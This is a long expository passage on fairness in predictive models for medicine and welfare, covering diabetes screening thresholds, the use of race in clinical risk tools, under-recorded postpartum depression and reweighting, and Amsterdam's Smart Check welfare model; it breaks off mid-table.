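Adjusting data so that groups have equal base rates makes sense when the difference between them is an error in the records, but many differences in medicine are real. *What is Fair?* (Gao, Chou et al., 2024), a review of fairness in machine learning for health, reports that researchers in the field seldom use demographic parity because disease prevalence often differs between groups. For example, multiple sclerosis is more common in women than in men.

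### Why disease rates differ

Some of the largest differences in disease rates are between men and women. Nearly all breast cancers occur in women, so a screening system that flagged equal shares of men and women would miss many cancers or send large numbers of healthy men for tests.

Ancestry matters most for inherited diseases. A child has sickle cell disease, a blood disorder, only if they inherit an altered haemoglobin gene from each parent. People with a single sickle cell gene have some protection against malaria, so the gene became common where malaria was widespread, especially in sub-Saharan Africa. The disease is therefore much more common among Americans of African ancestry than those of European ancestry.

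Two groups can also differ in risk because one is older. Scotland's public health agency calculates a score called SPARRA, which estimates a person's chance of an emergency hospital admission in the next year. Family doctors use it to plan preventive care. Thoma, Rogers and colleagues (2024), in *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics*, studied the scores of 4.3 million people. The 884,000 people over 65 had much higher scores than the 1.1 million under 25. Differences in their records of hospital treatment and prescriptions accounted for a large part of the gap. Demographic parity between these age groups would move preventive care from people over 65 to people under 25.

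Living conditions can affect scores more than age does. People in the most deprived fifth of Scottish neighbourhoods tended to have higher scores than those in the least deprived fifth, even though they were almost four years younger, with an average age of 40. The gap in scores narrowed but did not disappear when the researchers adjusted for differences in medical records. However, emergency admissions depend on access to care as well as illness, and Thoma and colleagues caution that routine health records can contain biases.

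SPARRA was well calibrated in almost every group, but its false discovery rates differed. At any given cut-off, flagged people who were young or among the least deprived were more likely than other flagged people to have had no emergency admission. This can happen with a calibrated score when one group has more members far above the cut-off, where flags are more often right. Thoma and colleagues argue against changing the score to remove such differences, because that would make its predictions worse overall without clearly improving the population's health.

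### Diabetes rates and screening rules

About one in ten Americans has type 2 diabetes, which can damage the heart, kidneys and eyes. A blood test can detect it early enough for drugs and changes in diet to help. Using survey data from 2011 to 2018, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) found in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that 11% of Asian American adults and 9% of white adults had the disease. They attribute such differences to environmental and genetic factors.

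The data come from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, a government survey that combines interviews with laboratory tests. Counting cases by laboratory test depends much less on who has seen a doctor than counting diagnoses does.

The US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that advises American doctors, recommended in 2021 that doctors test adults aged 35 to 70 for diabetes if their body mass index (BMI) is 25 or more. BMI is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. It also advises doctors to consider testing Asian Americans at a lower BMI, and suggests 23.

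Aggarwal, Bibbins-Domingo and colleagues (2022) used the same survey in *Diabetes Screening by Race and Ethnicity in the United States* to find thresholds that represent equal risk. They estimated the prevalence of diabetes among white 35-year-olds with a BMI of 25, who only just qualify for screening, and then found the BMI at which 35-year-olds in each other group had the same prevalence. They also calculated the equivalent ages at a BMI of 25, which the medical news site MDedge reports.

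| Group | Prevalence at age 35 and BMI 25 | Equivalent BMI at age 35 (range) | Equivalent age at BMI 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.4% | 25 | 35 |
| Asian | 3.8% | 20 (below 18.5 to 23) | 23 |
| Black | 3.5% | Below 18.5 (below 18.5 to 23) | 21 |
| Hispanic | 3.0% | 18.5 (below 18.5 to 24) | 25 |

A BMI of 18.5 is the bottom of the healthy range, so screening at equal risk would mean testing almost every black and Hispanic adult from the age of 35, including slim people. The estimated ranges are wide because the survey included few people of any one age and weight in each group. According to the American College of Physicians (2022), only 2,658 of the 19,335 participants were Asian American. The Task Force's figure of 23 for Asian Americans is at the top of the estimated range.

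A rule that uses the same age and BMI cutoffs for everyone can detect different shares of the cases in each group. *Detecting Dysglycemia Using the 2015 United States Preventive Services Task Force Screening* tested the Task Force's previous criteria on patients of community health centres. Among those who went on to develop diabetes or prediabetes, the criteria had identified 54.5% of white patients, 50.3% of black patients and 37.7% of Hispanic patients. Minority patients were more likely to develop the condition before 40 or at a normal weight, so the rule missed more of them.

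The American Diabetes Association recommends screening many more people. Its 2023 criteria cover 83% of adults without diagnosed diabetes, according to *Clinical performance and health equity implications*. They identify 95% of people with diabetes or prediabetes, with no overall difference by race or ethnicity, although the rates did differ among men. The criteria also select 73% of people with normal blood sugar, which leads to many unnecessary tests.

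### One risk threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies and colleagues start from the interests of the individual patient. Suppose a test costs c, including the patient's time and discomfort, and early treatment is worth b to someone who has diabetes. A person whose risk is r can expect to gain

r × b − c

from the test. The gain is positive when r is greater than c/b. If treatment is worth 50 times the cost of the test, everyone with a risk above 2% should have the test, whatever their group.

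Aggarwal and colleagues suggest a threshold of 1.5%, which corresponds to a benefit about 70 times the cost. Corbett-Davies and colleagues applied it to risks estimated from age, BMI and race for about 15,000 adults. The rule selected 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans, so it violated demographic parity. Among people without diabetes, it selected 79% of Asian Americans and 67% of white Americans, so the false positive rates were unequal too.

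To screen 75% of both groups, doctors would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for white Americans. An Asian American with a 2% risk would then not be tested, but a white American with a 1.1% risk would be. The following calculation shows the effect for 1,000 people at each of these two risk levels, assuming the benefit of detection is 70 times the cost of a test.

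| | 1,000 Asian Americans with a 2% risk | 1,000 white Americans with a 1.1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cases of diabetes | 20 | 11 |
| Benefit of finding them (in test costs) | 1,400 | 770 |
| Cost of testing everyone (in test costs) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Net benefit of screening (in test costs) | +400 | −230 |
| Screened with one 1.5% threshold? | Yes | No |
| Screened under parity at 75%? | No | Yes |

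Parity reverses both decisions. The health service does the same number of tests but finds 11 cases instead of 20. The Asian Americans miss a test that was worth having, and the white Americans get one whose drawbacks for them outweigh its benefits.

As in the hospital example, which group is worse off under parity depends on the shared rate. Screening 81% of both groups would give some white Americans unnecessary tests, while screening 69% would leave some Asian Americans without a useful test.

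Selection rates and false positive rates differ here because they depend on everyone above the threshold, including people whose risk is far above it. Whether a rule treats people alike depends on those close to the threshold, because they are the people a small change in the rule would affect. Two groups can face the same standard and still have different selection rates because more members of one group are at high risk. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality.

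Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that, for nearly every combination of risk distributions, no rule that makes the best decision for each person satisfies either demographic parity or equal false positive rates. Better predictors cannot remove this conflict when prevalence differs, because a group's average risk equals its prevalence whichever features the model uses.

A single threshold does not guarantee good treatment either. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated a model trained on inaccurate ages and BMIs for Asian patients. Its estimates clustered around the group's average risk, well above the 1.5% threshold, so it recommended screening for 97% of Asian patients instead of 81%. The risk scores were still calibrated, so checking calibration alone would have missed the unnecessary tests. Comparing selection rates might have prompted somebody to investigate.

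### What race adds to the decision

A single threshold represents the same risk for everyone only if the model estimates risk correctly in each group. Diabetes risk is hard to estimate correctly without using race. When Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated it from age and BMI alone, patients at the 1.5% threshold had an actual risk of about 1% if they were white and 3% if they were Asian.

In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) found that the errors persisted after they added other information to the model, including waist circumference, family history, income and health insurance. To measure how much the errors mattered for patients, they compared screening decisions with and without race, assuming that a test costs $100 and that detecting diabetes is worth 70 times as much.

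| Group | Same decision with or without race | Average gain per person from including race |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 84% | $7.77 |
| White | 93% | $1.60 |
| Hispanic | 96% | $0.05 |
| Black | 97% | $0.04 |

The average gain across the population was about $1.50. Most people's estimated risk is far enough from the threshold that a more accurate estimate does not change the decision. The decision changes only for people close to the threshold, where the benefit of a test roughly equals its cost. White patients gain mainly by avoiding unnecessary tests.

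The averages understate the effect on the minority of people whose decision changes. Among Asian Americans, that minority is 16%, and if the whole gain goes to them, it comes to almost $50 each. Removing race would also change selection rates. If nearly all the changed decisions follow the errors in estimated risk, the share of Asian Americans selected for screening would fall from 81% to about 65% and the white share would rise from 69% to about 76%, leaving the group with more diabetes screened at the lower rate.

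The argument about people near the threshold also applies to demographic parity. Screening 75% of each group would change the decision for about 6% of each. On the same assumptions, an Asian American with a 2.2% risk loses $54 by going without a test, and a white American with a 1% risk loses $30 by having one. These are the largest losses in each group, so the average cost of parity is at most about $3 per Asian American and $2 per white American. Asian Americans would lose more than twice as much if doctors removed race from the model. On these figures, parity is the wrong rule for diabetes screening, but it does little harm.

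The harm grows when tests are scarce. If a limited budget allowed tests for only the riskiest half of Americans, the cut-off would be a diabetes risk of about 6%. A person at that cut-off could expect to gain $320 from a test, so giving the test to someone at lower risk instead would be a serious loss. Coots and colleagues estimate that including race would then benefit minorities about ten times as much as it does without a shortage.

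In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to three other conditions. They measured net benefit on a scale where 1 is the value of treating or screening one person who has the disease or would develop it.

| Condition and decision | Same decision with or without race | Net benefit without race (per 10,000 people) | Additional net benefit from race (per 10,000 people) |
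|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease, statins | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer, preventive drugs | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer, CT scans | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

No racial or ethnic group gained more than 17 per 10,000 for any of the three conditions. Scarcity again increased the benefit. If only the quarter of people at highest risk of cardiovascular disease could have cholesterol-lowering statins, black patients would gain about 80 per 10,000 from a model that included race.

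These figures depend on simplifying assumptions. The team assumed that the existing models with race were accurate, and averaged their predictions to produce the versions without race. In the main analysis, the team also assumed that detecting a disease benefits every patient equally. If a group responds less well to late treatment, for example, early detection benefits its members more, and using race may improve decisions more than the table shows.

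### The dispute over race in clinical tools

American medicine has been moving away from using race in risk calculations. Many hospitals have replaced an equation for kidney function that adjusted for race, partly because the adjustment could give black patients lower priority for transplants. The American Heart Association has released PREVENT, a set of equations that predict cardiovascular disease without using race. In Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a doctor who welcomes the change recalls having to guess each patient's race or ask about it when software prompted, "Black, White, or other?"

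Critics worry that race-based tools encourage doctors and patients to treat social categories as biological ones, and that the tools could stigmatize people and reduce trust in medicine. Coots and colleagues write that a loss of trust could outweigh the benefit of including race where it improves decisions only slightly.

In *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), the economist Charles Manski defends using race to predict patients' risk of disease. Doctors already choose predictors for their accuracy and availability, without requiring proof that each one causes the disease, and he sees no reason to apply a stricter test to race. He accepts that genetic data and direct observation of patients' environments might eventually make race unnecessary. He attributes some patients' objections to a fear, rooted in American history, that others will misuse the information.

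Using race in an algorithm can also compensate for other information that is less reliable in some groups. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *New study suggests that sometimes, a race-based algorithm could improve health equity* describes research on family medical history, whose quality differs by race. Zink, one of the researchers, expects to find similar problems with other kinds of medical data.

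Better data on living conditions may reduce the need to use race in predictions. Gao and colleagues describe a study of models that predicted long hospital stays and deaths among patients with heart failure. The study used demographic parity to check whether the models classified patients from different ethnic groups as high risk equally often. Adding information on social conditions reduced the disparities without lowering overall accuracy. The difference in selection rates was a sign that the models lacked relevant data. The extra information that Coots and colleagues tried for diabetes did not have the same effect.

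Racial categories are also very broad. *Prevalence of prediabetes and diabetes vary by ethnicity among U.S. Asian adults* compared about 90,000 Chinese, Filipino and South Asian members of a northern California health plan with 283,000 white members, all aged 45 to 64. Diabetes was more common among Asian than white adults in every weight category, but among the Asian groups it was most common in Filipinos and South Asians. Aggarwal and colleagues did not have enough participants to examine such differences.

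A single "Asian" risk estimate can therefore repeat the error that including race was meant to correct. Suppose half the Asian patients of a certain age and BMI belong to a group with a 1% risk and half to a group with a 2.2% risk. A model that doesn't distinguish the two groups estimates a 1.6% risk for all of these patients and recommends testing them all. At a slightly lower BMI, the estimate might fall to 1.4% and the model would recommend no tests, even though the second group's risk could still be close to 2%.

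The problem extends beyond diabetes, as Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) indicate in the title of their paper *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*. Researchers also disagree on which racial categories to use. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, cite a review that found 14 different racial classifications in 60 papers on algorithmic fairness. They also cite evidence that a small change in definitions can double a measured disparity. This affects any comparison between groups, including the one demographic parity requires.

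### Training clinical models to meet fairness criteria

In *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (2022), Pfohl, Xu and colleagues added fairness requirements to the training of models that estimate the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease to help doctors decide who should take statins.

They compared models trained in the usual way with models trained using several fairness objectives. Some objectives penalized differences between groups in error rates or in how well the model ranked patients. Others were designed to improve results for whichever group the model served worst. The groups were defined by race, ethnicity, sex and existing illnesses, such as diabetes and chronic kidney disease.

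The measure of success was net benefit, which counts correct treatments and subtracts a penalty for unnecessary ones. For a treatment threshold t, it is

net benefit = correctly treated share − needlessly treated share × t / (1 − t).

Coots and colleagues used a 7.5% threshold for statins. At that threshold, t / (1 − t) is about 0.08, so one correct treatment outweighs about 12 unnecessary ones. Suppose a model selects 300 of 1,000 patients, 60 of whom would otherwise develop the disease. Its net benefit is 60 − 240 × 0.08, or about 41 per 1,000. If a fairness requirement changes which patients it selects, so that only 55 of the 300 would otherwise develop the disease, the net benefit falls to about 35.

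Training with a fairness objective typically gave no group a greater net benefit than ordinary training followed by a suitable threshold, whether or not the ordinary model's error rates differed between groups. A fairness objective can therefore close a gap between groups without making any of them better off.

None of the objectives required demographic parity, but Pfohl and colleagues explain why requiring it would cause the same difficulty. When prevalence differs between groups, forcing a well-calibrated model to satisfy parity or equalized odds usually moves the effective threshold away from the best one, makes the risk estimates less accurate, or does both. They recommend developing models that are calibrated and predict well for every group, then choosing a threshold based on the treatment's benefits and harms and patients' preferences.

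Their results assume that doctors can treat everyone above the threshold and that the data record the disease equally well in every group.

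## Postpartum depression, where records undercount some groups

Medical records capture postpartum depression, which follows childbirth, more completely in some groups than in others. No blood test detects it, so a case appears in the records only if someone asks the patient about her mood, she answers frankly, and a clinician diagnoses and documents it. American records often show lower rates among Black, Hispanic and Asian women than among white women. Treating these rates as if they were as reliable as the laboratory-based diabetes rates would send less help to women who may need it as much or more.

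### From illness to a recorded diagnosis

Surveys can detect symptoms that no doctor has recorded. *Racial And Ethnic Inequities In Postpartum Depressive Symptoms, Diagnosis, And Care* (Haight, Daw and colleagues, 2024) reports that a national survey of women who gave birth in 2018 found symptoms in 18% of Black women, 19% of Asian and Pacific Islander women and 11% of white women. The paper's own survey of 4,542 people who gave birth in 2020 in six states and New York City found symptoms in 16.0% of Black, 10.9% of white and 9.1% of Hispanic respondents, but these differences were not statistically significant.

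Most new mothers in the United States now answer a depression screening questionnaire at some point. MACPAC's *Access in Brief Postpartum Mental Health in Medicaid* (2025) cites a study in which 88% of Medicaid enrollees who gave birth in 2020 reported being screened at their postpartum visit. Medicaid is the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. A woman who misses that visit may be screened at her baby's check-up instead, but only 11 states require clinics to offer screening there.

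More screening does not necessarily lead to more diagnoses. *Perinatal depression screening and diagnosis* (Ryckman, Peters and colleagues, 2026) examined 79,992 deliveries in an Indiana health system that screened 90% of the women. The groups with higher odds of screening had lower odds of a diagnosis.

| Group | Odds of screening | Odds of a depression diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Black (compared with white) | 1.23 | 0.60 |
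| Hispanic (compared with white) | 1.39 | 0.51 |
| Asian (compared with white) | 1.31 | 0.16 |
| Mainly speaks another language (compared with English) | 1.31 | 0.36 |

These figures could reflect either missed illness or less illness, because the comparison does not account for differences in symptoms. Hall, Montoya and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the two in *Racial differences in diagnosis of perinatal mood and anxiety disorders*, which linked survey answers to insurance claims for 1,216 Medicaid enrollees in Michigan who had reported symptoms of depression during pregnancy or after the birth. Of these women, 44.5% of the white enrollees and 27.2% of the Black enrollees had a recorded mood or anxiety disorder. The gap remained after adjustment for age, other illnesses and stressful events, and did not narrow between 2016 and 2020.

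Some women who report symptoms on a short questionnaire do not have depression, so not all of them would be diagnosed even if clinicians made no errors. But these false alarms could explain the gap only if they were much more common among Black women, and there is evidence that some Black women underreport their symptoms. *Computer adaptive testing strategies for the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale (EPDS)* cites studies in which low-income Black women in cities reported milder symptoms than other women with the same diagnosis. One reason is fear that an honest answer will bring in child protective services.

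Identifying diagnoses from billing claims can lower the count further. Hall and colleagues counted a diagnosis only if it appeared in one hospital claim or two outpatient claims. A woman diagnosed at one outpatient appointment who never returned would count as undiagnosed. This rule reduces coding mistakes but makes the recorded outcome depend on access to care.

Among women with symptoms surveyed by Haight and colleagues, 28.4% of white and 22.4% of Black respondents said they had received a diagnosis, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap in treatment was much larger. Of those with symptoms, 67% of white respondents had received mental health care, compared with 37% of both Black and Hispanic respondents. A model trained to predict treatment could therefore underestimate need among Black women even more than one trained on diagnoses.

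Recorded rates also change when doctors screen more thoroughly. AONL's *Postpartum depression rates double in past decade* describes an analysis of more than 400,000 pregnancies at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health organisation. The diagnosis rate rose from 9.4% in 2010 to 19% in 2021, with increases of 280% among Asian and Pacific Islander women and 140% among Black women. Better screening may explain part of the increase.

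None of this proves that true rates are higher among Black women. *Are we validly assessing major depression disorder risk and associated factors* studied mothers in home-visiting programmes and corrected for errors in the screening questionnaire. Its adjusted estimates suggested that major depression was more common among white mothers than Black mothers.

### What equalizing the records does

The following example is invented. A hospital's files show postpartum depression in 6% of a first group and 9% of a second. Doctors detect 40% of the cases in the first group and 75% in the second, and they never diagnose a healthy woman. In that case

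recorded rate = true rate × detection rate,

so the true rates are 6% / 0.40 = 15% and 9% / 0.75 = 12%. The first group has more depression, although its recorded rate is lower.

| Per 1,000 women in each group | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Women with postpartum depression | 150 | 120 |
| Recorded cases | 60 | 90 |
| Unrecorded cases | 90 | 30 |
| Recorded rate | 6% | 9% |
| Recorded rate after reweighting | 7.5% | 7.5% |
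| True rate | 15% | 12% |

Reweighting raises the first group's rate from 6% to 7.5%, which is closer to its true rate, but makes the second group's rate less accurate by lowering it from 9% to 7.5%. Both rates are then too low, and the reweighted data don't show that the first group needs more help.

If the hospital knew the detection rates, it could calculate better weights. Each recorded case represents 2.5 real ones in the first group and 1.33 in the second, so the hospital could restore the true rates by using those numbers as weights and reducing the weight of everyone else to match. Reweighting for parity gives recorded cases weights of 1.25 in the first group and 0.83 in the second. Even the better weights assume that recorded cases resemble the missed ones. If doctors in the first group notice only women with a long psychiatric history, giving those women extra weight will not help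 a model find the others.

A model that reproduced every recorded diagnosis would appear perfect when tested against the records, but it would miss 60% of the ill women in the first group and 25% in the second.

The conclusion also depends heavily on the detection rates. If doctors detected 50% of the first group's cases instead of 40%, both groups would have a true rate of 12%. If they detected 60%, the first group's true rate would be 10%, below the second group's.

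### Models trained on diagnoses

*Comparison of Methods to Reduce Bias From Clinical Prediction Models* (Park, Hu and colleagues, 2021), the best-known test of data repair for postpartum depression, took its diagnoses from the Medicaid records of 573,634 women who gave birth between 2014 and 2018. Of these women, 55% were white and 38% were Black. After adjustment for risk factors, white women had 2.06 times the odds of a recorded diagnosis and 1.37 times the odds of using mental health services, compared with Black women.

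Park and colleagues trained logistic regression, random forest and gradient boosting models to predict each outcome. They then compared three remedies: reweighting, removing race from the model, and Prejudice Remover, which adds a penalty during training when predictions depend on race. The review *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models* also gives their results for reweighting when the outcome was service use.

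| Outcome and model | Black women's selection rate divided by white women's | Black women's detection rate minus white women's (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Depression, original | 0.31 | −19 |
| Depression, race removed | 0.61 | −5 |
| Depression, reweighted | 0.79 | +2 |
| Service use, original | 0.45 | −11 |
| Service use, race removed | 0.63 | −4 |
| Service use, reweighted | 0.85 | −2 |

The original logistic regression flagged Black women for depression less than a third as often as white women. Reweighting raised the ratio to 0.79. This was a clear improvement if Black women's true rate of depression is at least as high as white women's. If their rate is higher, even a ratio of 1 would be too low.

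The detection rates in the table cover only women with recorded depression, so a gap of 2 points gives no information about undiagnosed women, who matter most here. The women's general health provided better evidence of bias. According to Baxter, in *IBM examines best methods to reduce bias around AI in healthcare*, Black women whom the models placed at high risk were in worse health than white women with similar predictions. Park and colleagues attributed the low recorded rates to disparities in "timely evaluation, screening, and symptom detection among Black women".

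By a rough calculation, under-recording could explain most of the gap in the Medicaid records, but not all of it. In Hall and colleagues' Michigan data, Black women with symptoms had a recorded diagnosis 0.61 times as often as white women with symptoms. The odds ratio of 2.06 in the Medicaid records means that Black women's recorded rate was about half of white women's. If under-recording there was on the same scale as in Michigan, Black women's true rate was about 0.8 times white women's (0.5 divided by 0.61). The calculation combines different states and definitions of illness, and it would understate Black women's rate if they were less willing than white women to report symptoms in the survey.

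Liu, Joly and colleagues (2024) had to decide whether to use such a repair in a hospital. *Preparing for the bedside* evaluates a model that would flag patients at childbirth and suggest education, lifestyle counselling or a referral to a social worker. In the hospital's 2019 records, the rate of postpartum depression among non-white patients was 0.48 times the rate among white patients. In data from a wider research network, the two rates were almost identical. The team suspected that the hospital's figures measured how many patients received treatment rather than how many were ill.

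They therefore tried reweighting with the recorded rates and, separately, with a rate of one in seven from the medical literature. The following results are for patients in 2019, who were flagged if their predicted risk was above 30%.

| Model | Share of recorded cases detected | Non-white selection rate divided by white |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 0.40 |
| Race removed, then retrained | 94% | 0.49 |
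| Reweighted with recorded rates | 66% | 0.49 |
| Reweighted with the rate from the literature | 71% | 0.50 |

Reweighting came no closer to parity than removing race, and it missed about a quarter more of the recorded cases. The proposed help was cheap and did little harm, so missing a patient was worse than flagging one needlessly. The team therefore chose the model without race. Reviewers from the health system had also doubted that clinicians would know how to interpret race as a reason for a prediction.

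The chosen model detected recorded cases at similar rates in both groups but still flagged non-white patients half as often. Liu and colleagues warn that if the difference comes from underdiagnosis, the model could perpetuate it.

### Models trained on screening results

The models in *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders* (Wong, Saini and colleagues, 2024) predicted a different outcome, whether a patient would screen positive within nine days of delivery. The records came from Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital that has routinely screened patients with a live birth since 2017. Asking everyone the same questions removes the effect of doctors' choices about whom to ask and whom to diagnose.

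The data covered 19,430 patients, of whom 56% were non-Hispanic white, 12% Asian American or Pacific Islander, 10% Hispanic white and 7% Black. In 2022 the hospital switched from the PHQ-9, a general questionnaire, to the Edinburgh scale, which is designed for postpartum depression, and the team analysed the two separately. Patients from racial and ethnic minorities were more likely than white patients to screen positive, the reverse of the difference in the Medicaid diagnoses. Their odds of screening positive were 1.47 times those of white patients on the PHQ-9 and 1.38 times on the Edinburgh scale.

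Wong and colleagues trained the same three kinds of model as Park's team, using data such as age, insurance, birth complications and past psychiatric diagnoses. They used the gap in selection rates to check whether the models recovered the higher rates they expected among minority patients, and did not aim to make selection rates equal.

| Average difference, minority patients minus white patients | Without reweighting | With reweighting |
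|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (points) | +23.8 | +2.2 |
| False negative rate (points) | −18.4 | +1.8 |

The original models passed the check on direction, since they flagged minority patients more often and missed a smaller share of those who screened positive. But the gap in flags was 23.8 percentage points, while an odds ratio of 1.47 corresponds to a difference of at most 10 points in positive screens, whatever the base rates. The averages may weight the minority groups differently, but the models probably exaggerated the difference between groups.

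The models were also weak predictors. They ranked a patient who screened positive above one who screened negative only 60% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When predictions are this weak, many patients have a predicted risk near the cut-off, so a modest difference between groups can move many people across it.

Reweighting removed nearly all of the gap in flags. White patients screened positive less often than most other groups, so the method gave their positive results more weight. Wong and colleagues concluded that this may perpetuate bias against everyone else. The same formula had raised Black women's predicted risk when applied to Park and colleagues' labels, so its effect depended on whether the records contained diagnoses or questionnaire scores.

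Screening results also have weaknesses. A questionnaire in the first nine days misses depression that begins later. Cedars-Sinai also uses low cut-offs to refer more patients for help, so a positive screen is not a diagnosis. And if Black women understate their symptoms, the scores still undercount their illness. Some researchers recommend a lower cut-off for groups that under-report, which Wong and colleagues consider easier than correcting for missing diagnoses.

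A model's inputs can be incomplete too. White patients at Cedars-Sinai were more likely than Black, Hispanic or Asian patients to have been prescribed psychiatric medication before the birth. If past treatment raises a patient's predicted risk, women who never received treatment appear to be at lower risk than they are, even when the outcome is recorded accurately.

### Choosing what to predict

The standard example of a badly chosen outcome comes from outside maternity care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines software that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra help with complex illnesses. The software predicted each patient's future medical costs and treated high costs as a sign of high need. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients.

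But health systems spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that led to automatic enrolment in the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

An audit based on demographic parity would have led to the wrong correction. Black patients made up about 12% of the people in the study but 17.7% of those above the enrolment score, so the software already selected them at roughly one and a half times the white rate. Equalising the rates would have removed Black patients from the programme. When Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a rule that selected equally sick patients of both races, the Black share of those enrolled rose to 46.5%.

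In new models trained on different outcomes, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Their share rose without a target for either group because the number of chronic conditions is a closer measure of need than cost.

This remedy works only if the new outcome reflects need equally well in both groups. A count of chronic conditions also depends on diagnoses. If doctors miss more conditions in Black patients, a model that predicts the count will still underestimate those patients' needs, though probably by less than a model that predicts spending. Laboratory results can help identify diabetes or kidney disease, but there is no such test for depression.

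### Estimating true rates from incomplete records

A hospital could measure detection directly by interviewing a random sample of women from each group, including those with no diagnosis. Clinical interviews take time and require licensed professionals. In the invented example, the hospital would need about 2,000 interviews in each group to reliably distinguish true rates of 15% and 12%.

Shanmugam, Hou and Pierson (2024) developed a statistical alternative in *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence*. Hospitals often treat the injuries without recording that a partner caused them, so their records contain only some of the cases. The method estimates relative prevalence, the rate in one group divided by the rate in another, even when the number of missing cases is unknown.

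It treats the chance that a person in group g with symptoms x has a recorded diagnosis as a product,

P(recorded | x, g) = c(g) × r(x),

where c(g) is the group's detection rate and r(x) is the chance that someone with those symptoms has the condition. The records reveal only the product. If every detection rate were half as high and every risk twice as high, the files would look the same, so the method cannot recover absolute rates. It can recover the ratio between two groups' detection rates by comparing people with the same symptoms.

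In the invented example, women in the first group have a recorded diagnosis 0.53 times as often as women in the second group with the same symptoms, which matches the ratio of 40% to 75%. The ratio of the overall recorded rates, 6% to 9%, is 0.67. Dividing 0.67 by 0.53 gives 1.25, the correct ratio of 15% to 12%. The hospital would learn that depression is 25% more common in the first group, but not how common it is in either group.

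The calculation assumes that the same reported symptoms imply the same chance of illness in every group. This may not hold for postpartum depression, because women who understate their symptoms are more likely to be ill than their answers suggest. Suppose that, at any given level of reported symptoms, women in the first group are 1.5 times as likely to be ill as women in the second, but have a recorded diagnosis only 0.8 times as often. The method would then estimate a relative prevalence of 0.67 / 0.8, or 0.83, and wrongly rank the first group below the second.

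The method also assumes that doctors do not diagnose healthy people and that, within a group, they are equally likely to detect every case. If they detect severe depression more easily than mild depression in both groups, the estimate mainly compares severe cases. If they overlook mild cases only in the first group, the detection ratio varies with severity, so a single correction cannot be right for everyone.

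## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model and its reweighted data

Records of welfare errors depend on officials' decisions even more than records of depression depend on doctors' decisions. A city learns that an application was faulty only if an official investigates it, and the official then has to judge whether the fault matters. Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam used such records to develop Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. The city reweighted the data after a test suggested that the model treated migrants unfairly.

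A caseworker in Amsterdam reviews every application and can send a doubtful one to an investigator, who may request bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, flag fewer people and be right more often. It also wanted to avoid repeating a national scandal in which the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Most of those parents were migrants or migrants' children.

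### Training on past investigations

Smart Check used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them such as postcodes. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", a model that mostly adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff can see why an applicant scored high. The model flagged any application with a score above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register (a public list of government algorithms), one employee would then check the flag, a second would investigate and a third would decide on the benefit.

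The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, each labelled as "investigation-worthy" or not. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the methodology behind a journalistic investigation of the project, describes two weaknesses in these data. The city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

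### Different verdicts from the same results

European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and returned the totals. For the original model, Lighthouse Reports published the following rates for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Higher for |
|---|---|---|---|
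| Selection rate (flagged people as a share of the group) | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch, 1.5 times |
| False positive rate (wrongly flagged people as a share of those without a serious fault) | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch, 1.7 times |
| False positive share (wrongly flagged people as a share of the group) | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch, 1.3 times |
| False discovery rate (wrongly flagged people as a share of the flagged) | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch, 1.2 times |

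The first three measures suggest that the model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants, though to different degrees. The false discovery rate suggests that it was unfair to Dutch applicants, since flags against them were more likely to be wrong.

Dividing a group's false positive share by its false positive rate gives the share of its applicants whose applications did not merit investigation. That share is 17.68 / 43.88, or 40%, for non-Dutch applicants and 13.70 / 25.86, or 53%, for Dutch ones. The recorded base rates are therefore about 60% and 47%. The full results per 1,000 applicants are as follows.

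| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation-worthy and flagged | 354 | 209 |
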